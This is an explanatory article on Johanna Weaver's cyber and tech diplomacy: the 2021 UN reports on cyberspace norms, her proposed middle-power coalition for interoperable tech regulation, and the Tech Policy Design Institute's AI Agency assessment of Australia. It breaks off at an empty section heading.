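# Johanna Weaver on tech diplomacy, geopolitics and international AI governance

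## Weaver's career and her case for negotiated rules at the United Nations

Johanna Weaver is an Australian technology-policy specialist and former diplomat. Until June 2021 she led Australia's negotiations at the United Nations on what states may do to one another in cyberspace. She now runs the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), a think tank in Canberra. Her field is tech diplomacy, the bargaining among governments over rules for digital technology. In much of her public work, she argues that a country that builds little of the world's technology can still help decide how others use it.

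Weaver calls Australia a middle power, which here means a country that has real international influence but cannot match the United States or China and does not lead in building advanced AI. A middle power that wants rules can pursue them through a multilateral process, a negotiation open to all or most states, such as those at the UN. It can also use a minilateral forum, where a small group of states works together on chosen issues without waiting for universal agreement. Weaver learned to negotiate at the UN, and her case for rules starts with that experience.

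### From litigation to a think tank

Weaver was a commercial litigator before she became a diplomat. Towards the end of her first posting she read *Code 2.0* by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The book persuaded her that people could change how technology works, she recalled in auDA's *Leaders of Tech Q&A*, a late-2021 interview with the administrator of Australia's .au domain. She left the diplomatic service, retrained in cyber policy, and returned to the foreign ministry to set up Australia's cyber diplomacy practice, she said in December 2023 on a podcast of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. At the ministry she headed the Cyber Affairs Branch and worked closely with the country's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, according to Policy Forum's short profile *Johanna Weaver*.

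When her UN term ended, she founded the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University (ANU). The centre started as a pilot, and ANU later made it permanent. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) reports that the university cut the funding in late 2024 while it faced a $250 million deficit. In January 2025 Weaver relaunched the centre as TPDi, an independent not-for-profit, with co-founders Zoe Jay Hawkins, who had worked for the Australian government on communications, innovation and foreign policy, and Sunita Kumar, an entrepreneur.

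The trade news service MLex calls TPDi government-backed in *Government-backed tech think tank's new consultation to map Australia's AI capabilities*, but the institute also has funders in the technology industry. Information Age's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank* lists the federal finance and industry departments among the founding contributors, along with Apple, Amazon, Atlassian and the Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age. Startup Daily adds Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe. Weaver says a mix of funders protects the institute from capture by any one of them. It offers less protection against an interest that several donors share, and Atlassian's head of global policy also sits on the board. Weaver told the United States Studies Centre that capture was the biggest risk when governments hire large technology companies, because those companies can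 become the only voices anyone listens to. These sources don't show that funders steer the institute's conclusions, but several funders sell AI, and TPDi publishes on AI policy.

### Two UN groups and what they settled in 2021

From 2019 to 2021, Weaver represented Australia in two UN bodies that negotiated on the same subject in parallel. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had members from 25 states, whom the UN selected for "equitable geographical distribution" (United Nations, 2021). The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) admitted every member state. Both worked by consensus, so a single objection could block a text. Weaver thought the two complemented each other. In an interview during the talks, EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating Cyber Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, she said that the OEWG gave all countries a direct part in the rules, while the small GGE could go deeply into sensitive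 topics and look for common ground.

Both groups built on the work of earlier GGEs, which had agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace and in 2015 had recommended 11 voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, for instance that a state should not use digital tools to damage another state's critical infrastructure. The next GGE, in 2016–17, failed to produce a report. According to the American Society of International Law's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*, the experts could not agree on how international law applied in concrete cases, and international humanitarian law was one of the points in dispute.

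International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, aims to protect civilians by limiting what combatants may do. Few governments would say openly that they oppose it. ICT4Peace's *Incremental Progress Or Circular Motion* (2021) describes a dispute over what mentioning it would signal. Some states wanted confirmation that the law covered military cyber operations. Others feared that this would legitimise cyberspace as a place to fight.

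The OEWG reached consensus in March 2021, but only by dividing its report into two sections. The report reaffirmed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* highlights its affirmation that the voluntary norms add to states' binding legal obligations and do not replace them. Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor* noted that many delegations regretted that the statement on law was so general. Two months later, the GGE went further by acknowledging that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations during an armed conflict. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* called this the GGE report's "one major substantive step forward".

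Weaver has described that result more broadly, writing in an October 2023 article republished by Asia Times that Russia, China, the US, Australia "and every country in the United Nations" had explicitly recognised in 2021 that the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The group of 25 did so explicitly, but other states did so only indirectly, through the General Assembly's endorsement of the experts' report. Member states had used this method before, agreeing by consensus in resolution 70/237 to be guided by the 2015 GGE report, as the United Nations (2021) recalled in a draft of the OEWG's own report. Diplomats do distinguish between direct and indirect recognition. Japan welcomed the OEWG report precisely because all members had now affirmed the framework directly, although the OEWG affirmed it only in general terms.

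Weaver has said she is especially proud of Australia's role in securing the humanitarian-law language. Australia's other aims were more practical. It wanted guidance on how to carry out the 11 norms, which in 2021 were six years old and lacked detail. With Mexico, it proposed a national survey in which each state would report what it had done. It also supported a proposal, led by Egypt and France, for a permanent UN forum. During the pandemic, Weaver reported strong support for a proposal that the OEWG treat health infrastructure as critical infrastructure, so that the existing norm against damaging critical infrastructure would clearly cover hospitals and vaccine research.

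Weaver conceived a fellowship for women in cyber diplomacy, and five foreign ministries paid for 35 women to train in New York and take part in the UN talks. She told GovInsider in *Johanna Weaver, Special Adviser to Australia's Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, Australia* (2020) that it was her most impactful work of that year. In February 2020, women made as many interventions as men for the first time in UN discussions on cyber issues.

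### Why agree on a rule that states will break?

People often ask Weaver what the point of these rules is if states break them. She replies that when a state breaks a rule it negotiated and accepted, the others can hold it to its word. "If you haven't agreed the rules, you can't call it out," she told the United States Studies Centre.

Taken literally, Weaver's wording overstates the point, because a government can denounce an attack on a hospital whether or not states have agreed on any rules. But if the accused state has already agreed to a rule, it can no longer reply that its accusers invented the rule and that it never consented. This narrower claim is much easier to defend.

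She has also been clear that states can do more than call out a breach. In 2020 she described negotiation and holding violators to account as two sides of a coin. In a December 2019 interview, GovInsider's *Who decides on responsible state behaviour online?*, she said the likely responses were expelling diplomats, sanctions, law enforcement, or some combination of these. She ruled out retaliation. A state responding to a violation has to follow the rules it claims to be defending, or it loses its argument for them.

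This reasoning depends on two conditions. Somebody has to establish which state was responsible, which is often hard when criminals or volunteers do the hacking, and the rule has to be specific enough to show that the state breached it. A state that ignores one of the 11 norms has broken a political promise, but a state that attacks a hospital's systems in breach of international law has committed what lawyers call an internationally wrongful act, a far more serious charge. Governments have agreed that international law applies, but they have not agreed on much of how it applies. By October 2026, only 37 states had published national positions on the question, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). Including joint statements, such as those of the European Union and the African Union, raises the count to about half the UN's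 members.

### Ukraine as the test case

Russia invaded Ukraine less than a year after the 2021 reports, and cyber operations accompanied the invasion. Weaver, who had worked closely with Russian and Chinese negotiators on the text, later said that during those talks she never thought she would see such operations in an armed conflict. She argued that rules for cyberspace exist, and that it may still look like the Wild West in places because of "a lack of enforcement of those rules."

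In support, she pointed to three events from autumn 2023. Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, signalled that his office would collect and review evidence of cyber-warfare. An advisory board of the International Committee of the Red Cross, on which Weaver sat with experts from Russia, China and the US, published 25 recommendations for protecting civilians from digital threats. Two Red Cross advisers also proposed rules for civilian hackers. Spokespeople for Killnet, a pro-Russian group, and the Ukrainian IT Army then told the BBC that they would comply.

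The last of these is weak evidence, since a hacking group risks nothing by making a promise to a journalist. The court matters more, though its authority over war crimes comes from its own statute and doesn't depend on the GGE. Weaver expected the next round of prosecutions to include cyber operations. Almost two years later, Pavlova and Painter (2025), in *The UN's Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle*, could point only to a draft prosecution policy on cyber-enabled crimes.

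Weaver is right on the narrow point that a missing rule was not to blame, since Russia joined the consensus on humanitarian law in May 2021 and invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But she separates the existence of a rule from its enforcement too cleanly, because agreement on the rule has since weakened. Pavlova and Painter report that in the second OEWG, which ran from 2021 to 2025, China and Russia consistently blocked any reference to humanitarian law in the consensus text, repeating their argument that a mention would legitimise attacks. Australia and Switzerland pushed for a reference without success. *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that the final report also omitted a draft paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory, which would have been directly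 relevant to groups like Killnet. Governments can still cite the 2021 text against Russia, but it would be harder to say that every state still supports it.

### The sceptics

Joe Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, doubts that any of this changes what states do. In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (Devanny, 2025), he compared the applause at the end of the second OEWG with twenty years of results and found the record unimpressive. He thought the 11 norms stated the obvious and that states routinely flouted them. Cybercrime has grown since governments undertook not to tolerate it on their territory, and the planting of hostile code in other countries' infrastructure appears to have worsened since they promised to leave that infrastructure alone. He also thinks public attribution does little to restrain the states it names.

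That last observation matters because Weaver's argument depends on calling out having an effect. In July 2025 NATO condemned Russian cyberattacks on its members and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence, much the kind of response she had described in 2019, but the operations continued. Devanny offers a reason to expect this, taken from the security researcher Dave Aitel. Governments disagree internally, and while diplomats refine a consensus text, the military and intelligence services protect their own freedom to operate. On this view, a state's agreement at the UN may reflect only the position of its foreign ministry.

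Devanny's evidence of rising cybercrime shows that the norms have not solved the problem, but not how states would have behaved without them. He also acknowledges that the UN process did well at capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries with their cyber defences, although the US and Britain are cutting the budgets that pay for it. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is more positive. Its *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) credits the second OEWG with three consensus progress reports, a final report, a directory of contacts for governments to use in a cyber crisis, and a permanent successor body. Most of those achievements are procedures that make later agreement easier, and none imposes penalties.

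Weaver and Devanny both think the rules lack enforcement, but they disagree about where diplomats should spend their effort. Devanny would put more of it into smaller forums and into pressure on those who break the rules. Russia has proposed a binding treaty for years, but a treaty would not obviously help, since Pavlova and Painter observe that states that violate political commitments also violate treaties.

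### The permanent mechanism in its first year

The successor body, the Global Mechanism, is roughly the standing forum that Australia had wanted. Pavlova and Painter expected it to struggle. Like the OEWG, it makes every decision by consensus. They called this "a recipe for failure" because the states with the most to lose from accountability can block it indefinitely. They also objected to the rule that lets a single government bar a company or research group from the formal sessions without giving a reason.

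Events so far in 2026 have mostly borne them out. At the opening session in March, Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. The meeting closed without agreement on an agenda or on who would run the working groups, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reported. Governments then blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again pushed for legally binding agreements at the first full plenary, on 20–24 July.

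The July meeting avoided deadlock. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair confirmed Australia and Egypt as joint leaders of the working group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *GM summaries*. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that the chair should not have made the appointments herself. The working groups first meet on 7–11 December 2026, and until then the mechanism will have little to show beyond a schedule. EU Cyber Direct also warns that making the mechanism permanent removes the time pressure that led earlier groups to compromise. Because the new body reviews its own workings every five years, it can put off hard questions.

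Weaver has moved some way towards the sceptics. At a summer school for cyber diplomats in Tallinn in 2025, she praised the UN's efforts but said that progress there was slow. "We can't wait for perfect consensus," she said in an interview reported in Plantera's *Cyber diplomacy and the fight for values-based technology*, and she called for coalitions that act with purpose. She also insisted that the rules "must work for everyone" and that smaller nations needed a larger part in making them. These two aims are in tension, and the difficulty follows from her own argument. A coalition can agree on a rule faster than 193 states can, but it cannot hold states outside it to a promise they did not make.

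## How Australia should act between the United States and China

Weaver's fullest plan for such a coalition is "System update: An Australian-led new deal for tech", an essay she wrote with Hawkins. It was published in June 2025 in *Tech Wars* (Pearlman, 2025), an issue of the journal Australian Foreign Affairs about the struggle between Washington and Beijing to develop and control technology. Weaver and Hawkins want Australia to bring together countries that intend to regulate technology on their own terms. Weaver expanded on the essay in Per Capita's *Digital New Deal with Johanna Weaver* (2025), which was about whether Australia could lead in imagining a future that neither the US nor China controls.

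In 2022, Weaver was writing mainly about what the US was doing to China, but by 2025 she also worried about what the US might do to its friends.

### From chip controls to "System update"

In *Clampdown on chip exports is the most consequential US move against China yet*, published by The Conversation, Weaver explained how the Biden administration cut off China's access to the most advanced computer chips on 7 October 2022. The controls barred exports to China of these chips and of the software, equipment and components China would need to make its own. They also restricted Americans with specialist skills from working with Chinese entities. The controls affected manufacturers outside the US too, because every advanced chip factory in the world depended on US technology and would lose access to it if it refused to comply. China had 7% of the world semiconductor market in 2021, against 46%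 for the US, and could not make the most advanced chips itself.

Weaver predicted that historians would see that day as the moment when "US and Chinese technology decoupling became inevitable." Decoupling means reducing the ties between the two countries. She limited the prediction to technology and left open whether their economies could separate. Her editor asked whether she wanted to be so definitive. She did, and she stood by the prediction a year later in the United States Studies Centre's *Professor Johanna Weaver on AI, international humanitarian law and cyber security*. She added there that decoupling meant countries would hold back a technology until it was well developed and on the market, but could still work with China on clean technology, for example.

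Later evidence fits that modest definition better than the word "inevitable". Zhang (2026), of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, wrote in May that neither power can fully isolate itself without substantial costs to itself and the world economy. She treats a lasting technological rupture as something Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could still prevent. US policy hasn't moved consistently in one direction either. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, to approved customers in China.

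Weaver expected China to escalate, but she doubted that it would withhold rare earths, the elements needed for most high-tech components. China controlled 80% of the rare-earth supply chain, but she thought that cutting off supplies would be "an uncharacteristically symmetrical response" and would probably hurt China as much as the US. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports anyway, which gave it a good deal of bargaining power.

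By then Weaver had turned her attention to Washington. In an interview that the journalist James Riley reported in *Building a multilateral coalition for global tech regulation*, she described three upheavals: AI was advancing very fast, Trump was helping to drive a shift in global power, and the world had more significant conflicts than at any time since the Second World War. She compared this to inventing electricity just as the Berlin Wall fell, though with worse implications for democracies. She said the US was leaving a vacuum in international affairs and Australia should help fill it. Plantera reported that in Tallinn the same year she warned that others would fill it otherwise, "and we might not like the values they bring".

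In 2026 Weaver discussed the rivalry with guests on her podcast, Tech Mirror. For *Tech + Trump* she interviewed Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation that works to strengthen American competitiveness. For *China + Tech* she spoke to Tim Coghlan, an Australian analyst in Beijing, about China's strengths and vulnerabilities and how far AI has spread there, "even down to the neighbourhood running track". Both conversations covered what the rivalry means for middle powers. The guests' assessments are not evidence of Weaver's own views.

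### What the coalition would do

Weaver and Hawkins call their proposal the Interoperable Tech Regulation Initiative. According to Riley, its members would seek protection by acting as a group. Weaver described the underlying problem as how governments can "reassert national sovereignty to regulate technology within our borders."

Interoperable rules can differ from country to country but are compatible enough that a company can meet several sets without starting again each time. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* uses a healthcare algorithm to show what can happen without them. Its developer might satisfy the European Union's strict data rules, then face conflicting US state laws and a security review before exporting it to China. The article cites a 2023 finding by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that interoperable frameworks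 could increase cross-border AI services by 11–44% a year.

Technology companies like this idea too. Google's charitable arm paid for *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2026). Companies want lower compliance costs, whereas Weaver wants governments to have more power to regulate them. One agreement could do both. But the rule that is easiest to follow in twenty countries may be a weak one, and by adopting it the coalition would give up some of the regulatory power it was set up to protect.

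Riley's account names no prospective members. The best guide to Weaver's thinking is her 2023 remarks to the United States Studies Centre. She said Australia is a small economy that mostly adopts technology made elsewhere, so if it regulated AI dramatically on its own, companies would leave. It needed partners, including some that were "a little uncomfortable" because they did not fully share its views on democracy and human rights. She suggested India, Indonesia and Singapore, and said a joint proposal from those three and Australia would get a much better reception in Southeast Asian forums or at the UN than one from the US or China. She also thought Australia was more useful to its American ally when it had an independent voice.

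That was a plan for winning votes in someone else's forum. The 2025 proposal would require more of its members, who would have to adopt compatible laws and support one another when a larger power objected to those laws. An uncomfortable partner may be willing to co-sponsor a general principle but is less likely to change its own law on, for example, online speech to fit Australia's. Australia might not want the compromise needed to make the two laws compatible either.

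### What Australia would bring

Weaver told Riley that Australia had a long record of technology negotiations at the UN and had been the first country to appoint a cyber ambassador. She also pointed to its online safety rules and its inquiries into digital platforms. She acknowledged "a lot of problems" with regulation at home, but said Australia, unlike most countries, had "actually done stuff".

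Australia has tried to regulate online platforms, with mixed results. Stilgherrian's (2026) show notes for a March interview with Weaver and Hawkins link to several examples. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator went to court to make the social media platform X remove footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church, but she dropped the case after several setbacks. Australia later barred children from social media, and by the end of March 2026 Meta, TikTok and Google were under investigation for allegedly breaking the ban. That month pornography sites had to start checking the ages of Australian users. Several websites stopped accepting new registrations from Australia, and apps that disguise a user's location rose sharply in the download charts.

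These cases support Weaver's argument for partners better than a list of successes would, because Australia can tell other governments from experience which companies comply, which go to court and which leave. They also bear on her point in Tallinn that a country loses credibility abroad if its actions at home contradict what it says there. In March 2026, the Australian government was still under pressure to deliver the digital duty of care it had promised, a law that would make platforms prevent harm to their users.

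### Standing together against coercion

The boldest part of the proposal is a promise of mutual support against economic coercion by other countries. If one member were targeted, Weaver told Riley, then in principle "we will stand with that country", with the market power of the whole group behind it.

Australia could need that help itself. Its government has proposed a news bargaining incentive to push large platforms into paying news publishers. Because the platforms could pay the publishers directly, the government can argue that this is media policy, not a tax. But the University of Sydney's *Labor news bargaining incentive looks like a digital services tax* (2025) explains why Washington may not accept the distinction. Trump has called digital services taxes discriminatory and has authorised trade investigations and tariff threats against countries that pursued them. The US Trade Representative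 was already reviewing parts of Australia's digital regulation.

If the US imposed tariffs on Australia over this policy, the other members could issue a joint statement, which would be easy but would probably deter nobody. They could also impose their own tariffs, but that would raise prices for their importers and invite US retaliation, all to help Australian newspapers. Max Broad of the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, said in Ear to Asia (2026) that a larger state can use the trade that benefits a middle power as leverage against it. This applies to the ally being asked to help as well as to the target.

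The European Union has had a legal instrument for collective retaliation since 2023, but it also has a common trade policy, which a loose coalition would lack. Coalition members may even profit when another member is targeted. When China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020, exporters in friendly countries had a strong commercial incentive to take over the lost sales. Weaver's phrase "in principle" leaves these issues to be negotiated.

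A less demanding version might work better. If a dozen countries adopted similar rules at about the same time, Washington would have to punish all of them or explain why it had singled one out. The compatible laws would then provide most of the protection, and no member would need to promise a trade war.

### Which forums could carry it?

The AI summits can produce declarations and voluntary commitments, but they cannot bind anyone. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the focus had moved towards economic and social benefits. Weaver welcomed the Bletchley declaration as part of a shift away from letting technology companies "mark their own homework." She also thought existential risk was taking up too much of the conversation and wanted more attention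 to discrimination and bias in the AI people already used. She told the United States Studies Centre that good regulation of today's harms would largely give governments the tools for the larger risks as well.

That is plausible for some tools, such as audits and duties to report incidents. It is less convincing for dangers that a government would have to catch during a model's training or before its release. After the New Delhi summit, Weaver discussed it on Tech Mirror with guests including Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch and David Masters of Atlassian, one of TPDi's funders. The themes included sovereignty, social impact and human capital.

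The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year and may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments can discuss AI but cannot make binding rules. Its meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The US voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. Weaver has said little publicly about either body. Her complaint about waiting for consensus applies less to the scientific panel than to talks between diplomats.

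The Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the US, has no treaty or secretariat. Its leaders and ministers agree on projects, and each government carries them out under its own laws. Australia's foreign ministry also set up the Quad Tech Network to connect researchers in the four countries unofficially, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) described. India was due to host the leaders' summit in 2025, but it did not happen that year. In *Ignore the headlines, the global order isn't dead, it's being reset*, former Australian prime minister Scott Morrison hoped that a date would soon be set.

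Weaver's one specific proposal for the Quad concerns ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Many victims keep quiet because they fear regulators, lawsuits or embarrassment, so governments see only part of the problem. In November 2023 Australia announced a no-fault, no-liability reporting scheme, in line with a recommendation from Weaver's centre at ANU. Under such a scheme, a business can tell the government about an attack without the report being used to blame it. Weaver wanted the other Quad countries to adopt similar schemes, and told the United States Studies Centre that their combined data would start to show how the ransomware business model operates.

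This is a good example of what a small group can do without Russia's agreement. The same gangs attack companies in many countries, so combining reports from four countries could reveal patterns that one country's reports would not, such as which industries a gang prefers or how much it settles for. Each country would have to pass or adapt its own law, and the four would need common definitions and a way to share reports without exposing the victims. Australia already has a law, passed in 2024, that requires businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours and limits how agencies may use the information.

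Better data alone would not lead to arrests, though, and it would place no new obligation on governments that shelter ransomware gangs. Weaver also now questions the reliability of the United States, one of the four members. It may be more reliable on ransomware, since American companies are frequent victims and Washington would gain from the data too.

Standards bodies bring technical experts together to agree on specifications for products and systems. Their standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them, but they can be widely adopted. ISO 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, has gained "considerable traction", according to Tech Policy Press. Weaver has said little about standards bodies in public. Her initiative could still use them, because two countries with different laws can both accept the same standard as proof that a company has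 complied.

### Coalitions without the United States

At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the US delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants international rules. The US still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, as China did. It objects to international bodies having authority over AI, but it remains keen on groups that it leads.

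The main example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to EU Tech Loop's *Competing for AI influence*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Less than seven weeks later, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement supporting innovation and workforce development. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents that statement as the beginning of an American response.

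The countries Weaver would recruit already belong to the US-led Pax Silica. Australia and Singapore were early signatories, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. Members can still regulate technology companies, but they have something to lose if they quarrel with Washington about it.

Middle powers are nonetheless working together more. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* uses a dataset of their technology cooperation from 1991 to July 2025 and finds rapid growth over the last five years. The jump after 2021 predates Trump's second term, which suggests that demand for partners would outlast him. Weaver's 2025 diagnosis, which emphasises Trump, therefore covers only part of the cause. The dataset shows that governments are cooperating, but not whether their cooperation changes what the US, China or the large companies do.

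Money limits what these coalitions can attempt. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites estimates that private AI investment in the US approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. No group of middle powers can match that. Brookings recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses of AI, where buyers care more about security, reliability and legal control than about price. Governments already have authority there, and can set conditions for an AI system that a hospital or an electricity grid uses without American permission.

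Frontier AI is much harder. In 2023 Weaver told the United States Studies Centre that governments could control the most powerful models better than most technologies, because they could identify the models by their power use and track the chips. But as she explained in her article on the export controls, the US has most of the control over those chips. Washington used export controls again in June 2026, this time to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A coalition that excludes the US could inspect a model before a company sold it in members' markets, but not one that the company trained and used only inside the United States.

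The company could also decide not to sell there. Weaver's answer to that risk is for many countries to act together, since leaving twenty countries costs a company far more than leaving one. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so the threat would be effective only if much larger markets joined, such as India, Japan or the European Union.

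## AI agency as an alternative to AI sovereignty

Before Australia bargains over AI, alone or in a coalition, its government needs to know what the country has that others want. *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, published by the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi) in June 2026, attempts such an inventory. It sets out the AI Agency Tool, a method for judging a country's position in AI, and applies it for the first time, to Australia.

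Zoe Jay Hawkins was the report's lead author, and her co-authors include Meredith Hodgman, Vili Lehdonvirta and Mercedes Page. APO's *Rebecca Razavi*, an author page at an Australian policy library, lists Razavi as another co-author. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute worked on the project with TPDi. Weaver has argued publicly for the idea behind the report, but the method is TPDi's work, not hers alone.

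The project originally aimed to define "sovereign artificial intelligence" for Australia through a consultation, which Weaver discussed with MLex in September 2025. By November, TPDi had decided that the term was part of the problem.

### Why "sovereign or not" is the wrong question

AI sovereignty usually means a state's control over the AI it depends on, but people also use the term for national self-reliance, the preservation of a culture, and the autonomy of individuals. A country can have some of these without the others. A minister who promises sovereign AI could mean a data centre in Sydney owned by an American company, or an Australian company's product that runs on an American model.

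TPDi's larger objection is that most countries would fail a yes-or-no test. Even the United States buys advanced chips made in Taiwan. If nearly every country fails, the test can't help a government distinguish dangerous dependencies from harmless ones. AI also has many components, so a country with excellent medical records but no chip factory needs a separate assessment of each. Weaver, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Research reveals Australia's AI advantages are overlooked*, calls the choice between complete self-sufficiency and complete dependence a "false binary" and says every country relies on others.

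TPDi defines AI agency as a country's power to shape its AI future. Razavi presented the draft in January 2026, and the talk's abstract, Oxford Internet Institute's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), described agency as something a country can exercise "even while embedded in dense networks of dependence". A government with agency can steer what happens, protect its interests and keep some of the economic value, even if it buys a great deal from abroad.

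TPDi says its approach neither abandons nor dilutes sovereignty. It treats sovereignty as the goal, and controlling everything at home as one way of pursuing it that most countries can't afford and don't need. Brookings similarly warns that a country dependent on foreign AI may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control. That supports TPDi's case for looking beyond the legal question. The warning also applies to TPDi's own approach, because a country doesn't gain practical control just because its government talks about agency instead of sovereignty.

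The Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi) was less careful about this at first. In *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025), the Australian Computer Society, which helped fund the work, described the November draft as a proposal to replace the concept of sovereignty. In *Have Your Say*, its feedback form for the draft, TPDi wrote of a shift "from sovereignty to agency, from control to capability". The final title has "Expanding" where the draft had "From". That suits the method better, because even the draft tool rated domestic control alongside access, resilience and leverage. Control belongs there because a government may reasonably want it for, say, military systems or police records, even when a foreign supplier has always been reliable.

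TPDi was also not the first to contrast AI agency with AI sovereignty. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, argued in May 2025 that greater agency could protect countries against geopolitical shocks. Others have kept the word "sovereignty" but changed its meaning. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute offers governments ways to expand "national agency" and says that countries that negotiate their place ambitiously will not see their sovereignty eroded. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, makes agency one of three pillars of sovereignty. TPDi does the reverse and includes a sovereignty rating in its agency score. The two schemes might well lead to similar policies, but governments discussing "agency" with each other will have to check that they mean the same thing.

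### From a list of capabilities to a score

TPDi divides AI into six layers. In the November draft, these were infrastructure and physical resources, data and how organisations manage it, models and their uses, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance. In the final version, the six layers contain 103 capabilities, and an assessor follows the same steps for each one.

Critical minerals, one of Australia's best results, and AI chip manufacturing, one of its weak points, show how this works. TPDi reached the final verdicts on both, but the reasoning in between is an illustration that applies TPDi's categories to well-known facts about the two industries.

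The assessor begins with maturity, meaning how developed the capability is. Australia has a large mining industry but refines far less than it mines, and it has no factory that makes advanced AI chips.

Next comes the sovereignty rating, which has four elements:

- **Control** is the traditional core of sovereignty. The minerals lie in Australian ground, and Australian governments license the mines and can restrict exports. Australia has no comparable hold over chips. Even a new factory would bring only partial control, since advanced chip plants depend on American technology.
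- **Access** concerns how well a country manages its international partnerships. Australian miners need foreign refiners and customers. Australian companies can buy AI chips abroad for as long as the US government allows it.
- **Choice** is about resilience, or what a country can do when a partner lets it down. Very few companies could replace a lost supplier of AI chips. In minerals, Australia's position is weaker than its deposits suggest, because China dominates rare-earth processing and a miner may struggle to find another refiner.
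- **Leverage** is the pursuit of competitive advantage. Other countries need Australian minerals, so Australia can ask for something in return. It has no chips of its own to bargain with.

The assessor then considers global scarcity. A strength is more useful in a negotiation if few others share it. Mineral deposits are unevenly spread, and no government can create them through legislation. The ability to make advanced chips is rarer still, but that rarity benefits only the places that have it and makes Australia's dependence on them more serious.

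TPDi combines maturity, sovereignty and scarcity into an AI agency score, which it describes as "a measure of national competitive advantage". Critical minerals score very high, while chip manufacturing scores low. The November draft had already reported lower agency in producing accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

The last step is to recommend an action, and a poor score does not automatically lead to a recommendation to spend money. TPDi wants the government to prioritise minerals, through investment or better coordination, but does not want Australia to start making AI chips. Hawkins would use the minerals to secure a supply of chips.

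### What TPDi found in Australia

Salivio (2026) reported in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* that more than 250 experts from government, industry, research and civil society contributed to Australia's 2025 AI Agency Assessment. TPDi rated the country's overall maturity as "emerging" but its agency as very high in eight capabilities. According to Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026), five of these are kinds of data: medical, geospatial, demographic, infrastructure, and environmental and resource data. The other three are critical minerals, international influence (including shaping norms), and the development of computer vision models, which interpret images.

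Another 58 capabilities have high agency, only two have low agency, and 35 are in between. Hawkins concludes that Australia is "in a stronger position than we give ourselves credit for".

A country with emerging maturity can have high or very high agency in 66 of 103 capabilities, partly because maturity is only one component of agency. A country that has barely developed a capability can still do well on access if it has reliable foreign partners, and on choice if it has several of them. This is reasonable, since a hospital with three dependable suppliers of a scanner has little reason to build its own. But it means that a country can score highly and still depend heavily on foreign partners.

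The totals also depend on how TPDi drew up its list. If it had treated the five kinds of data as one capability, Australia would have had four areas of very high agency with the same assets. The totals give every capability equal weight, although losing access to advanced chips would hurt Australia's use of AI far more than a weakness in most other capabilities. The individual ratings are therefore more useful than the totals.

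Australia does less well on Stanford University's 2025 index of "AI vibrancy", which ranked it 28th of 36 countries and 30th on economic competitiveness, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *A Map for the AI Economy*. The two results could both be right, since Australia may have useful assets and still turn fewer of them into businesses than its competitors do. But TPDi has published an assessment only of Australia, so it cannot yet show whether 66 is a good score compared with other countries.

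### The government's plan against the assessment

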